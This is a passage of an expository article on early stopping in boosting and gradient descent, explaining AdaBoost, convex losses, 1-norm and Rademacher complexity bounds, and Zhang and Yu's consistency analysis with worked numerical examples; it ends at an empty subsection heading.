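# Early stopping as capacity control in boosting and gradient descent

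## Boosting, gradient descent and the complexity term

Early stopping means halting an iterative learning algorithm before it has finished minimising its error on the training data. People use it chiefly with boosting, which builds one accurate predictor by adding many crude ones one at a time, and with gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights of a single predictor a little at each iteration. Both methods lower the training error step by step and, if they run long enough, can fit noise in the sample as well as its pattern. The usual way to pick the stopping time is to hold some data back, check the error on it during training, and keep the predictor with the lowest error. This procedure doesn't depend on the theory, which concerns what stopping restricts and whether an algorithm needs it at all. One family of answers treats stopping as capacity control, because an algorithm that halts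 early can reach only a limited set of predictors, and a limited set is less able to fit noise.

Da Cunha, Larsen and Zou (2026), in *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners*, trace boosting to a theoretical question that Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked in 1988: whether any method that does only slightly better than guessing can be used to build one with arbitrarily small error. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it can. Freund and Schapire (1997) introduced the practical algorithm, AdaBoost, in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*. They explain the idea with a gambler who consults an expert on horse races. The expert cannot give a complete method for picking winners but can always offer a rule of thumb for a particular set of races, such as betting on the horse that has won the most races recently. Boosting chooses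 which races to ask about and combines the expert's answers.

### Risk, empirical risk and three losses

The data are $m$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, independent draws from one unknown distribution, with labels $y_i$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A predictor $f$ gives each input a real number. The sign of $f(x)$ is the predicted label and its size is a sort of confidence, so the product $a = y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. A loss $\phi$ turns that product into a cost. Three losses recur in the theory:

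- exponential: $\phi(a) = e^{-a}$
- logistic: $\phi(a) = \ln(1 + e^{-a})$
- squared: $\phi(a) = (1 - a)^2$, which for labels of $\pm 1$ equals $(f(x) - y)^2$

The three losses treat a confident mistake very differently. At $a = -3$ the exponential loss is 20.1, the squared loss 16 and the logistic loss 3.05. The squared loss is also 4 at $a = +3$, even though the prediction there is confident and correct. All three are substitutes for the share of wrong labels, which is what a classifier is meant to minimise. *Boosting Algorithms* (Bühlmann and Hothorn, 2007) points out that boosting cannot minimise that share directly, because it is neither differentiable nor convex in $a$.

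The empirical risk is the average loss on the sample, and the risk is the expected loss on a new example:

$$\hat Q(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi(y_i f(x_i)), \qquad Q(f) = E\,\phi(y f(x)).$$

The Bayes risk is the lowest risk any predictor can reach, and a method is consistent if its risk approaches the Bayes risk as $m$ grows. If the label at $x$ is $+1$ with probability $p$, the best output there is $\tfrac12 \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the exponential loss, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the logistic loss and $2p - 1$ for the squared loss. Each has the same sign as the more likely label, so minimizing the risk under any of these convex losses also minimizes the classification error. For the exponential and logistic losses, the best output is finite when the labels are noisy, meaning $0 < p < 1$. But a training sample usually contains each input only once, so it shows no label noise, and its empirical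 risk under these two losses keeps falling as the outputs grow without limit.

### Boosting as greedy minimisation

Boosting draws on a base class $S$ of simple predictors. The standard example is the set of one-split trees, or decision stumps: each looks at a single feature, compares it with a threshold, and answers $+1$ on one side and $-1$ on the other. An ensemble is a weighted sum of such base learners. Zhang and Yu (2005), in *Boosting with Early Stopping*, put the whole family of boosting algorithms into one form. Start from $f_0$, usually the zero function. At round $k$, search for the base learner $g_k$ in $S$ and the step size $\alpha_k$ that together make $\hat Q(f_k + \alpha g)$ as small as possible, then set

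$$f_{k+1} = f_k + \alpha_k g_k.$$

The procedure is greedy because it never adjusts the weights from earlier rounds. When $\alpha_k$ is unrestricted, choosing it is a line search, but many versions cap the step at $h_k$ instead.

AdaBoost is this procedure with the exponential loss and a line search. Give example $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{-y_i f_k(x_i)}$, scaled so that the weights sum to 1. Adding $\alpha g$ multiplies the loss on an example by $e^{-\alpha}$ if $g$ labels it correctly and by $e^{\alpha}$ if not. So if $e_k$ is the total weight of the examples that $g$ gets wrong,

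$$\hat Q(f_k + \alpha g) = \hat Q(f_k)\left[(1 - e_k)\,e^{-\alpha} + e_k\, e^{\alpha}\right].$$

The bracket is smallest at $\alpha_k = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1 - e_k}{e_k}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{e_k(1 - e_k)}$. The best $g$ is therefore the one with the least weighted error, in which the examples that the ensemble currently handles badly count most. If $e_k = \tfrac12 - \gamma_k$, where $\gamma_k$ measures the advantage over guessing, then the bracket is at most $e^{-2\gamma_k^2}$. Every misclassified example has an exponential loss of at least 1, so the share of training errors cannot exceed $\exp(-2\sum_k \gamma_k^2)$. Freund and Schapire proved this bound in 1997 without presenting AdaBoost as the minimisation of a loss. Leo Breiman, and then Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani, interpreted it that way soon afterwards.

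### Two rounds by hand

As an example, six points lie on a line at $x = 1, \dots, 6$, with labels $+, +, +, -, -, +$. The true rule is $+$ up to 3 and $-$ from 4 onwards, but each label has a 1/6 probability of being flipped. In this sample, only the label at $x = 6$ is flipped.

In the first round, every example has weight 1/6. The best one-split tree predicts $+$ to the left of 3.5 and $-$ to the right. It misclassifies only the example at $x = 6$, so $e_0 = 1/6$ and the step size is $\tfrac12\ln 5 = 0.805$. The empirical risk falls from 1 to 0.745.

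Reweighting now puts half of the total weight on the example at 6 and a tenth on each of the others. Under these weights, the tree from the first round has an error of exactly one half, which is no better than guessing. The best tree now has its threshold to the left of all the points and predicts $+$ everywhere. It misclassifies the examples at 4 and 5, so $e_1 = 0.2$ and the step size is $\tfrac12 \ln 4 = 0.693$. The empirical risk falls to 0.596.

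| $x$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| label | + | + | + | − | − | + |
| weight, first round | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| $f_1(x)$ | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.805 | −0.805 | −0.805 | −0.805 |
| weight, second round | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| $f_2(x)$ | 1.498 | 1.498 | 1.498 | −0.112 | −0.112 | −0.112 |

$f_2$ still misclassifies the example at 6, because in a vote between two base learners the one with the larger weight always wins. But it is only barely wrong there, and the loss reflects that. The training error is 1/6, while the exponential bound guarantees at most 0.669. A third round adds a tree that predicts $-$ to the left of 5.5 and $+$ to the right, with step size 0.733. The ensemble then matches every training label, including the flipped one.

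### Gradient descent beside it

In its simplest form gradient descent works on a linear predictor $f(x) = w \cdot x$, with one weight for each feature of the input. It starts from $w_0 = 0$ and repeats

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla \hat Q(w_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the gradient $\nabla\hat Q$ lists how fast the empirical risk changes with each weight. To see boosting in the same terms, treat the output of every base learner in $S$ as a feature. An ensemble is then a very long weight vector, mostly zeros. Gradient descent would move every weight at once, each in proportion to its own derivative, while boosting moves a single weight per round, the one that pays best.

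Bühlmann and Hothorn describe a version in between the two. In each round, it computes the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the current prediction at each training point, fits a base learner to those $m$ numbers, and adds a small multiple of that learner, say 0.1, to the ensemble. With the squared loss, the numbers are proportional to the residuals, which are the differences between the labels and the predictions. With the exponential loss, they are proportional to the labels multiplied by AdaBoost's weights.

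Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study gradient descent on the logistic loss with more features than examples. Some weight vector then labels the whole training sample correctly, however noisy the labels are, and the length of $w_t$ grows without bound as the iterations continue, as it can in boosting. In their simulation, with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time had a risk and a classification error close to the best possible. Both rose once gradient descent started to fit every training label.

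### Measuring how rich a set of predictors is

To say that a stopped algorithm can reach only a limited set, one needs a measure of size. For a single ensemble the natural one is the 1-norm, the smallest possible sum of absolute weights with which the ensemble can be written:

$$\|f\|_1 = \inf\Big\{\sum_j |w_j| \;:\; f = \sum_j w_j g_j,\ g_j \in S\Big\}.$$

The infimum matters because boosting can give weight to both a base learner $g$ and its negation $-g$, and these weights partly cancel. An ensemble that holds $g$ with weight 0.8 and $-g$ with weight 0.3 has a weight sum of 1.1 but a 1-norm of 0.5. In the six-point example nothing cancels, and the 1-norm after three rounds is $0.805 + 0.693 + 0.733 = 2.231$. Each base learner's output is at most 1 in absolute value, so the ensemble's predictions cannot exceed its 1-norm in absolute value. For gradient descent, the matching quantity is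 the Euclidean length of $w$.

The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. One-split trees on a line have VC dimension 2. A threshold to the left of two points, between them or to their right, with the sign chosen freely, yields all four labellings. With three points, no single threshold produces $+, -, +$. With $\ell$ real-valued features, the VC dimension of one-split trees is the largest $d$ for which $\binom{d}{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} \le 2\ell$, as Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2022) proved in *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features*. That gives 6 for ten features and only 13 for a thousand.

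These small numbers describe the base class, not the ensembles built from it. Three one-split trees together produced the labelling $+, +, +, -, -, +$, which no single tree can produce, and with enough trees a weighted sum can match any labels on any number of distinct points. Da Cunha and colleagues quantify the difference by finding the largest number of points for which, under every labelling and every weighting of the points, some base learner beats guessing by a fixed edge. For one-split trees this number can grow like the square root of the number of features, while the VC dimension grows only like the logarithm of the number of features.

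Rademacher complexity asks how well a class can match pure noise. Draw random signs $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_m$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half, and let the class do its best to agree with them:

$$R_m(S) = E \sup_{g \in S} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sigma_i\, g(x_i).$$

A class with a single function scores 0 and a class that can produce every labelling scores 1. One-split trees at three points on a line match six of the eight sign patterns perfectly and score 1/3 on the two alternating ones, for an average of 5/6. The score drops as the sample grows, and for a class of VC dimension $d$ it is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the sample size. Zhang and Yu note that trees with a limited number of leaves satisfy a bound of this form.

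### Three parts of the excess risk

Suppose boosting stops at round $k$ with ensemble $f_k$. How much worse is it than some fixed ensemble $\bar f$ that one would have been glad to find? Adding and subtracting the two empirical risks gives an identity that Zhang and Yu use as the frame of their analysis:

$$Q(f_k) - Q(\bar f) = \underbrace{[Q(f_k) - \hat Q(f_k)]}_{\text{ensemble's gap}} + \underbrace{[\hat Q(\bar f) - Q(\bar f)]}_{\text{comparison gap}} + \underbrace{[\hat Q(f_k) - \hat Q(\bar f)]}_{\text{optimisation shortfall}}.$$

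The comparison function $\bar f$ is arbitrary because a best ensemble may not exist. With the exponential loss, for example, there may be no finite sum that attains the infimum. One can choose $\bar f$ with risk as close to the Bayes risk as the base class allows, though this usually requires a larger 1-norm.

The comparison gap, the difference between $\bar f$'s average loss on the $m$ examples and its risk, is of order $1/\sqrt m$ regardless of the number of rounds, because $\bar f$ was chosen without looking at the sample. The optimisation shortfall shrinks as training goes on, and turns negative once the ensemble fits the sample better than $\bar f$ does. The ensemble's gap is harder to bound because the algorithm picked $f_k$ for doing well on this sample, so the law of large numbers for a fixed function does not apply. The standard approach is to bound the gap simultaneously for every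 predictor the algorithm could have reached, and this uniform bound is the complexity term. For ensembles of 1-norm at most $\beta$, it is at most $\beta R_m(S)$ times a constant that depends on how steep the loss is. It cannot decrease as $\beta$ grows, because a larger limit admits more ensembles.

We can compute all of this exactly for the six examples if we assume that new inputs fall on the same six positions equally often. The best possible output for the exponential loss is $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which equals $\pm 0.805$ for $p = 5/6$ or $1/6$. These are the outputs of $f_1$, so $f_1$ can serve as $\bar f$.

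| rounds | 1-norm | empirical risk | risk | ensemble's gap | shortfall | excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| 1 | 0.805 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.498 | 0.596 | 0.932 | 0.335 | −0.149 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 2.231 | 0.465 | 0.895 | 0.430 | −0.280 | 0.150 |

The comparison gap is zero throughout because one in six labels in the sample is flipped, which happens to match the true rate. After one round, boosting has the best possible predictor, and later rounds only fit the flipped label. The empirical risk keeps falling, but the gap grows faster than the shortfall drops. The risk need not rise steadily, and here it falls slightly between rounds two and three, even though the classification error on new examples rises from 0.167 to 0.278.

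The same pattern appears in larger simulations. Zhang and Yu boosted one-split functions on 100 examples from a problem whose Bayes classification error is 0.25, using the squared loss and a shrinking cap on the step size. After 32 rounds the ensemble roughly followed the true curve. After 1,024 rounds it looked random, though the training error was still falling.

Theorists differ over what controls the gap between an ensemble's training and test error in practice. Zhang and Yu attribute it to the 1-norm of the weights. Each round can add only a limited amount to this norm, so stopping early keeps the ensemble in a set with a small complexity term. Others attribute it to the number of base learners, since an ensemble of $k$ rounds is a vote among at most $k$ of them and the VC dimension of such votes grows with $k$. Researchers studying gradient descent with the squared loss have found that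 the algorithm fits the strong patterns in the data first and the weak ones, in which noise outweighs signal, later, so stopping early leaves most of the noise unlearned. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, doubt that boosting needs early stopping, because in their experiments test error usually did not rise as the ensemble grew. They explain this by the margins of the training examples. An example's margin is its label times the ensemble's output, divided by the 1-norm of the weights.

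## The view that stopping limits the norm of the ensemble's weights

Zhang and Yu's 2005 proof that boosting with early stopping is consistent has a numerical half and a statistical half. The numerical half shows that an ensemble with a modest 1-norm can come close to the lowest empirical risk. The statistical half uses a limit on the step sizes to bound the 1-norm, then uses that bound to limit how far the risk can exceed the empirical risk. This second argument depends only on how far the ensemble can be from its starting point when training stops, and not on how boosting chooses its base learners.

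### From step caps to the 1-norm

After $k$ rounds the ensemble is the starting function plus $k$ weighted base learners, $f_k = f_0 + \sum_{i<k} \alpha_i g_i$, and each step obeys its cap, $|\alpha_i| \le h_i$. A single term $\alpha_i g_i$ has a 1-norm of at most $|\alpha_i|$, because writing it with the one weight $\alpha_i$ is already one way to write it. The triangle inequality, by which the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, then gives

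$$\|f_k\|_1 \;\le\; \|f_0\|_1 + \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} h_i \;=:\; s_k.$$

Zhang and Yu choose the caps without looking at the sample, so every $s_k$ is known before training begins. The actual 1-norm can be well below $s_k$, because some steps fall short of their caps and a base learner added at one round may partly cancel its negation from an earlier round.

In their simulation, the cap at the $i$-th round was $i^{-2/3}$. The caps add up to about 7.1 after 32 rounds and 27.8 after 1,024 rounds, so training 32 times as long raised the limit on the norm about fourfold. With a constant cap of 0.1, the limit would have risen from 3.2 to 102.4. With a line search there are no caps to add up, so a limit on the norm needs a different argument.

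The same limit holds when the steps become infinitely small. Su, Li and Liu (2026), in *When Does ℓ2-Boosting Overfit Benignly?*, study this form of boosting with the squared loss, where the weights move continuously and time $t$ replaces the total step size. The weights start at zero and their 1-norm can grow at a rate of at most 1, so at time $t$ it is at most $t$. Su and colleagues also derive a stopping rule that needs no tuning, which halts boosting once the correlation between the residuals and the best-matching base learner has dropped to the level that noise would produce. They prove that the prediction error on the training inputs then shrinks at the best rate any method can guarantee for true signals of limited 1-norm, provided the 1-norm of the weights stays within a constant multiple of the signal's. They have to assume this condition because the bound of $t$ alone does not guarantee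 it if the rule stops late.

### From the 1-norm to the complexity term

Let $\gamma(\beta)$ be the steepest slope of the loss $\phi$ between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, the interval that holds every output of an ensemble of 1-norm at most $\beta$. Zhang and Yu prove that, on average over samples,

$$E \sup_{\|f\|_1 \le \beta} \big[Q(f) - \hat Q(f)\big] \;\le\; 2\,\gamma(\beta)\,\beta\,R_m(S).$$

The proof has three steps, each of which accounts for one of the factors 2, $\gamma(\beta)$ and $\beta$.

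The factor 2 comes from symmetrisation. The risk of $f$ is its expected average loss on a second sample of $m$ fresh examples, so the left-hand side is at most the expected value of the largest difference between the average losses on the two samples. Swapping the $i$-th examples of the two samples doesn't change this expected value, because both come from the same distribution. We can therefore multiply each difference in loss by a random sign $\sigma_i$. Bounding the two samples' terms separately then gives two copies of the Rademacher complexity of the functions $\phi(y f(x))$.

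The factor $\gamma(\beta)$ comes from replacing the losses with the ensembles' outputs. We fix all the signs except one and average over that one. The average is half the largest value, over pairs of ensembles $f$ and $f'$, of a sum in which the chosen example contributes $\phi(a) - \phi(a')$, where $a = y f(x)$ and $a' = y f'(x)$. This difference is at most $\gamma(\beta)\,|a - a'|$. The two ensembles are interchangeable, so we can assume $a \ge a'$ and drop the absolute value. The bound is then what the example would contribute if the loss were the linear function $\gamma(\beta)\,a$. Repeating this for each example bounds the complexity of the losses by $\gamma(\beta)$ times that of the ensembles. The labels drop out because $\sigma_i y_i$ has the same distribution as $\sigma_i$.

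The factor $\beta$ reflects the fact that a convex combination does no better than its best member. For an ensemble $f = \sum_j w_j g_j$ with $\sum_j |w_j| \le \beta$,

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i f(x_i) \;=\; \sum_j w_j \left[\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i g_j(x_i)\right] \;\le\; \beta\,\sup_{g\in S}\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i g(x_i),$$

provided that $S$ contains the negation of each of its members, as one-split trees do. Putting the whole weight $\beta$ on the single best base learner achieves equality. The ensembles of 1-norm at most $\beta$ therefore have Rademacher complexity exactly $\beta R_m(S)$. By this measure, a weighted sum of ten thousand trees is no richer than one tree multiplied by $\beta$.

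On 10,000 examples with ten features, one-split trees can produce at most 200,000 labellings, 20,000 for each feature. A standard bound for finite sets of functions then gives $R_m(S) \le \sqrt{2\ln(200{,}000)/10{,}000} \approx 0.05$. If boosting starts from zero and each step is capped at 0.1, $\beta$ is 5 after 50 rounds. The logistic loss has a slope of at most 1, so the bound on the gap is $2 \times 1 \times 5 \times 0.05 = 0.5$. This guarantee is weak, because an ensemble that outputs zero everywhere already has a logistic risk of 0.693. After 10 rounds the bound is 0.1.

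The number of rounds affects the bound only through $\beta$. Fifty rounds with a cap of 0.1 and 5,000 rounds with a cap of 0.001 have the same total step size and the same bound, although the second ensemble may contain a hundred times as many trees. On this view, the stopping rule should limit the total step size.

### How fast the norm may grow with the sample

Consistency requires the gap to vanish as $m$ grows, but the 1-norm must also be allowed to grow, since an ensemble of fixed norm generally cannot approach the Bayes risk. For base classes such as trees with a limited number of leaves, $R_m(S)$ is of order $1/\sqrt m$. The condition on $\beta$ is then that $\gamma(\beta)\,\beta$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt m$. What this allows depends on the slope of the loss:

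- For the logistic loss, $\gamma(\beta) \le 1$, so $\beta$ must grow more slowly than $\sqrt m$.
- For the squared loss, $\gamma(\beta) = 2(\beta+1)$. The product grows like $\beta^2$, and $\beta$ must grow more slowly than $m^{1/4}$.
- For the exponential loss, $\gamma(\beta) = e^{\beta}$. The product $\beta e^\beta$ stays below $\sqrt m$ if $\beta$ grows more slowly than $\log m$, which is the condition Zhang and Yu state. A fixed fraction of $\ln m$ also works if the fraction is below one half.

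The next table lists the largest $\beta$ for which the bound on the gap is at most 0.5. It assumes $R_m(S) = 5/\sqrt m$, which matches the example above at $m = 10{,}000$.

| $m$ | logistic | squared | exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 100,000,000 | 500 | 15.3 | 4.7 |

At the smallest sample size, the limit on the norm is slightly higher for the exponential loss than for the squared loss. With 10,000 times as much data, the limit is 100 times as large for the logistic loss and about 13 times as large for the squared loss, but only 3.3 higher for the exponential loss.

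The exponential loss is so restrictive because the bound has to hold for every ensemble in the set, including one that is wrong with full confidence on some inputs. Suppose a small region of inputs has probability $1/m$. A sample of $m$ examples misses it about 37% of the time. When that happens, an ensemble with $y f(x) = -\beta$ in the region has no added empirical risk from it, but its risk goes up by $e^{\beta}/m$. At $\beta = \ln m$ that is 1, as much as the risk of the zero function. For $m = 10{,}000$ and the same $\beta$, which is 9.2, the squared loss would add about 0.01 and the logistic loss about 0.001. So a limit of order $\log m$ isn't just a product of a crude proof, at least when the base class is rich enough to single out such regions. AdaBoost with a line search can exceed this limit quickly. In the six-point example, the 1-norm reached 2.23 after three rounds, while $\ln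 6$ is 1.79.

Zhang and Yu warn against comparing the rates across losses, since each loss approximates the underlying distribution in its own way. The rates therefore don't show that the logistic loss is better than the exponential. The best output under the exponential loss is half the best output under the logistic loss, so the exponential loss needs half the norm for the same problem. The best output under the squared loss always lies in $[-1, 1]$.

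The comparison gap also depends on the norm. The loss of $\bar f$ on any example is at most $\phi(-\|\bar f\|_1)$, so the gap is typically at most $\phi(-\|\bar f\|_1)/\sqrt m$. For $\|\bar f\|_1 = 3$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the bound is 0.03 with the logistic loss, 0.16 with the squared loss and 0.20 with the exponential loss.

Because the complexity term covers all ensembles of 1-norm at most $\beta$ at once, it still applies when the stopping point depends on the data. Zhang and Yu use this in their consistency theorem, which shows that any rule is consistent if it stops after at least $k_m$ rounds with a 1-norm of at most $\beta_m$, where $k_m$ goes to infinity with $m$ and $\beta_m$ satisfies the growth condition. As $m$ grows, the limit $\beta_m$ rises and the range of acceptable stopping times widens. In Zhang and Yu's simulations with larger samples, the best stopping point came later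 and the risk curve around it was flatter. They suggest that this is one reason practitioners often find it hard to make boosting overfit.

### The same argument for gradient descent

Gradient descent has no step caps in this sense, but it can lower the empirical risk only so far, and this limits how far the weights can move. Suppose that $\hat Q$, as a function of the weight vector $w$, is $L$-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. With a step size $\eta \le 1/L$, each step then guarantees a decrease:

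$$\hat Q(w_{t+1}) \;\le\; \hat Q(w_t) - \eta\Big(1 - \frac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\|\nabla\hat Q(w_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \hat Q(w_t) - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\|\nabla \hat Q(w_t)\|^2 .$$

Summing over $T$ steps, and using the fact that the loss cannot go below zero, gives $\sum_t \|\nabla \hat Q(w_t)\|^2 \le 2\hat Q(0)/\eta$. Since gradient descent starts at zero, the length of $w_T$ is at most $\eta$ times the sum of the gradient lengths. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a sum of $T$ numbers is at most $\sqrt T$ times the root of the sum of their squares. Therefore

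$$\|w_T\| \;\le\; \eta\sqrt{T \sum_t \|\nabla\hat Q(w_t)\|^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{2\eta T\,\hat Q(0)}.$$

For the logistic loss, $\hat Q(0) = \ln 2$, and at $\eta T = 100$ the bound is $\sqrt{200 \times 0.693} \approx 11.8$. If the inputs have unit length, $L$ is at most 1/4 and $\eta$ can be as large as 4, so $\eta T = 100$ can mean 25 steps of size 4 or 1,000 steps of size 0.1. The triangle inequality alone gives a much weaker limit of 100, since the logistic gradient has length at most 1 here.

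The Rademacher complexity of linear predictors with $\|w\| \le W$ is $W$ times the expected length of the vector $\frac1m\sum_i \sigma_i x_i$, because the best $w$ points along that vector. With unit-length inputs and independent signs, the cross terms average to zero, so the expected length is at most $1/\sqrt m$. For $m = 10{,}000$ and $W = 11.8$, the gap is therefore at most $2W/\sqrt m \approx 0.24$, about a third of the logistic risk at the starting point.

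For the gap to vanish under the logistic loss, $\eta T$ must grow more slowly than $m$. Under the squared loss, the slope also increases with the norm, so $\eta T$ must grow more slowly than $\sqrt m$. The curvature of the exponential loss has no upper limit, so there is no finite $L$ and the argument does not apply as it stands.

Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, obtain a sharper version when $\hat Q$ is also convex. For every reference vector $z$,

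$$\hat Q(w_T) - \hat Q(z) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\eta T}\Big(\|z\|^2 - \|w_T - z\|^2\Big).$$

The proof adds up how much closer each step brings the weights to $z$. Setting $z = 0$ gives $\|w_T\|^2 \le 2\eta T\,[\hat Q(0) - \hat Q(w_T)]$, so the loss affects the bound only through how much it has fallen. If the logistic empirical risk has fallen to 0.3 by $\eta T = 100$, the bound on $\|w_T\|$ is 8.9, compared with 11.8 if the $\hat Q(w_T)$ term is dropped.

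The same inequality gives a limit that doesn't grow with time if training stops at a given level of loss instead of after a given number of steps. Suppose training stops at the first step $t$ where the empirical risk is no higher than that of a fixed reference vector $u$. One step earlier, the left-hand side of the inequality with $z = u$ was positive, so $\|w_{t-1} - u\| \le \|u\|$ and the length of $w_{t-1}$ is at most $2\|u\|$. With the logistic loss and unit-length inputs, the last step adds at most $\eta$. Wu and colleagues use this argument for logistic regression with more features than examples. Nobody knows the best $u$ in practice, so they present their result as a guarantee for gradient descent with an optimally tuned stopping time, not as a usable rule.

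The square-root growth also carries over to a form of boosting. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025) bounds how far a classifier's predicted probabilities stray from the observed frequencies. One case it covers is kernel boosting, which uses a kernel-smoothed gradient instead of choosing a single base learner. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound for $T$ rounds of step size $\eta$ contains a training term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\eta T}$ and a complexity term that grows like $\sqrt{\eta T/m}$. The two balance when $\eta T$ is of order $\sqrt m$, which gives a bound of order $m^{-1/4}$. Halving this bound takes four times the total step size and sixteen times the data. The analysis assumes that some function in the kernel's space separates the training labels with a fixed margin.

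For boosted trees, Futami and Nitanda analyse a variant that scales down the old ensemble whenever it adds a tree. The ensemble is always a convex combination of trees, so the 1-norm of its weights never exceeds 1 and the complexity term doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The update rule can therefore limit the norm without any stopping. Their training-error guarantee for this variant requires trees at least as deep as the number of features, which they describe as deeper than is typically necessary in practice.

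### A stopping time computed from the bound

If the complexity term is accurate enough, one could use it to compute a stopping time without held-out data. Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, for linear regression trained by gradient descent rather than boosting. The "L1-norm" in the title refers to a predictor's average absolute error, not to the weights, which enter through their Euclidean length.

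They train with the squared loss, starting from zero and with infinitely small steps. At each moment they bound the expected absolute error on new data, up to a constant, by

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m |w\cdot x_i - y_i| \;+\; \frac{2C\,\|w\|}{\sqrt m},$$

where $C$ is a bound on the typical length of an input. The first term falls during training and the second rises, so the sum usually goes down and then up. The absolute error is what makes this usable. For the $p$-th power of the error, the complexity term carries a factor $pM^{p-1}$, where $M$ is the largest possible error on any input. This is the slope $\gamma$ again, and at $p = 1$ it equals 1, so the unknown $M$ has no effect on where the minimum lies.

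Finding that minimum doesn't require training. With the squared loss, the training errors are a sum of components that decay like $e^{-\lambda_i t}$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the training inputs. Hoang and colleagues separate the few large eigenvalues, which carry most of the signal, from the many small ones, and use both groups to compute a time $t^+$ up to which the bound is certain to be falling. This time coincides with the bound's first minimum unless certain terms in the formula change sign before then. A rougher version is $\frac{1}{\lambda_1}\ln\frac{\Gamma}{\Omega}$, where $\Gamma$ and $\Omega$ summarise the contributions of the large and the small eigenvalues at the start of training. Their ratio acts like a signal-to-noise ratio.

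They tested the rule on synthetic data and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. For MNIST, they trained a neural network with four hidden layers of ten units, froze those layers, and retrained only the ten output weights, starting from zero, on 10,000 images.

| task | computed $t^+$ | minimum of the bound | lowest test error at | test error at $t^+$ | test error at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
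| 3 against 5 | 342 | 357 | 356 | 0.1166 | 0.1172 |
| 0 against 1 | 415 | 415 | 418 | 0.0582 | 0.0590 |

The computed stopping times, in steps of gradient descent, come within 4% of the best ones, which is impressive for a method that doesn't train the output weights or use test data. But these experiments are a mild test of early stopping, because ten weights can hardly overfit 10,000 images. Stopping improves the test error by only about 0.5% in one task and 1.4% in the other. The error curve is also very flat, so although the rough formula gives a stopping time of 508 steps for 0 against 1, the test error there is still only 0.0586. The bound is far above the error it limits, at 0.2138 against 0.1166 for the 3s and 5s.

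On synthetic data, the rule works better with more examples per feature. For heavy-tailed inputs with 256 features and 16,384 examples, it stops at step 45, when the best stopping time is step 46. With 512 examples, it stops at step 0. It also fails when there are more features than examples, as in Wu and colleagues' simulation, because the complexity term outgrows the training error almost immediately.

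### How much the norm ball overstates

Zhang and Yu point out that boosting may effectively search a much smaller set than all the ensembles with the same 1-norm. They call their complexity analysis "rather crude" and mention sparsity (the use of few base learners) as another measure that might suit boosting better. After $k$ rounds an ensemble contains at most $k$ base learners, each chosen greedily, whereas the norm ball contains combinations of any number of them, including those boosting is unlikely to reach.

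In the six-point example, the bound is much larger than the actual gap. With the inputs fixed at the six positions, the Rademacher complexity of one-split trees is $31/48 \approx 0.65$. If we treat the 1-norm after three rounds, 2.231, as fixed in advance, the bound on the gap under the exponential loss is $2 \times 9.31 \times 2.231 \times 0.646 \approx 27$, while the actual gap was 0.43. A tree that predicts $+$ everywhere with weight 2.231 lies in the same ball and has a gap of 1.53, so boosting found an ensemble with less than a third of the gap that the ball allows on this sample. The proof overstates the gap possible within the ball by a much larger factor, mainly because it uses the steepest slope of the loss over the whole interval.

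The size of the bound is also too loose to be useful in Zhang and Yu's own simulation with 100 examples. After 32 rounds, when the ensemble still roughly followed the true curve, the limit on the 1-norm was 7.1. With the squared loss, this gives a bound of roughly 28 on the gap, while the risk of predicting zero everywhere is only 1. The bound's rate is still useful because it guarantees that the gap eventually vanishes. The bound guarantees a small gap when the norm is small, but it doesn't show that the gap is large when the norm is large.

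Zhang and Yu tested the stopping times their theory suggests. For the squared loss, stopping at a total step size of about $m^{\rho}$ is consistent for any $\rho$ below 1/4. They tried $\rho = 1/6$ and the borderline value $1/4$, and compared both with cross-validation, which used a third of the training data to choose the stopping point. With all three methods, the error fell towards the Bayes error as the sample grew. Cross-validation was the most reliable, and it stopped later than either theoretical rule.

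## Why an ensemble with small weights can still fit the data

A small 1-norm keeps the risk close to the empirical risk, but an ensemble that outputs zero everywhere has the smallest 1-norm and is useless for prediction. Early stopping therefore helps only if the empirical risk is low enough when training stops. Zhang and Yu prove that it is, provided that some ensemble of moderate 1-norm fits the data well. Their proof concerns only the optimisation, so it holds for every sample, even if the labels are noisy.

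### A reference instead of the minimiser

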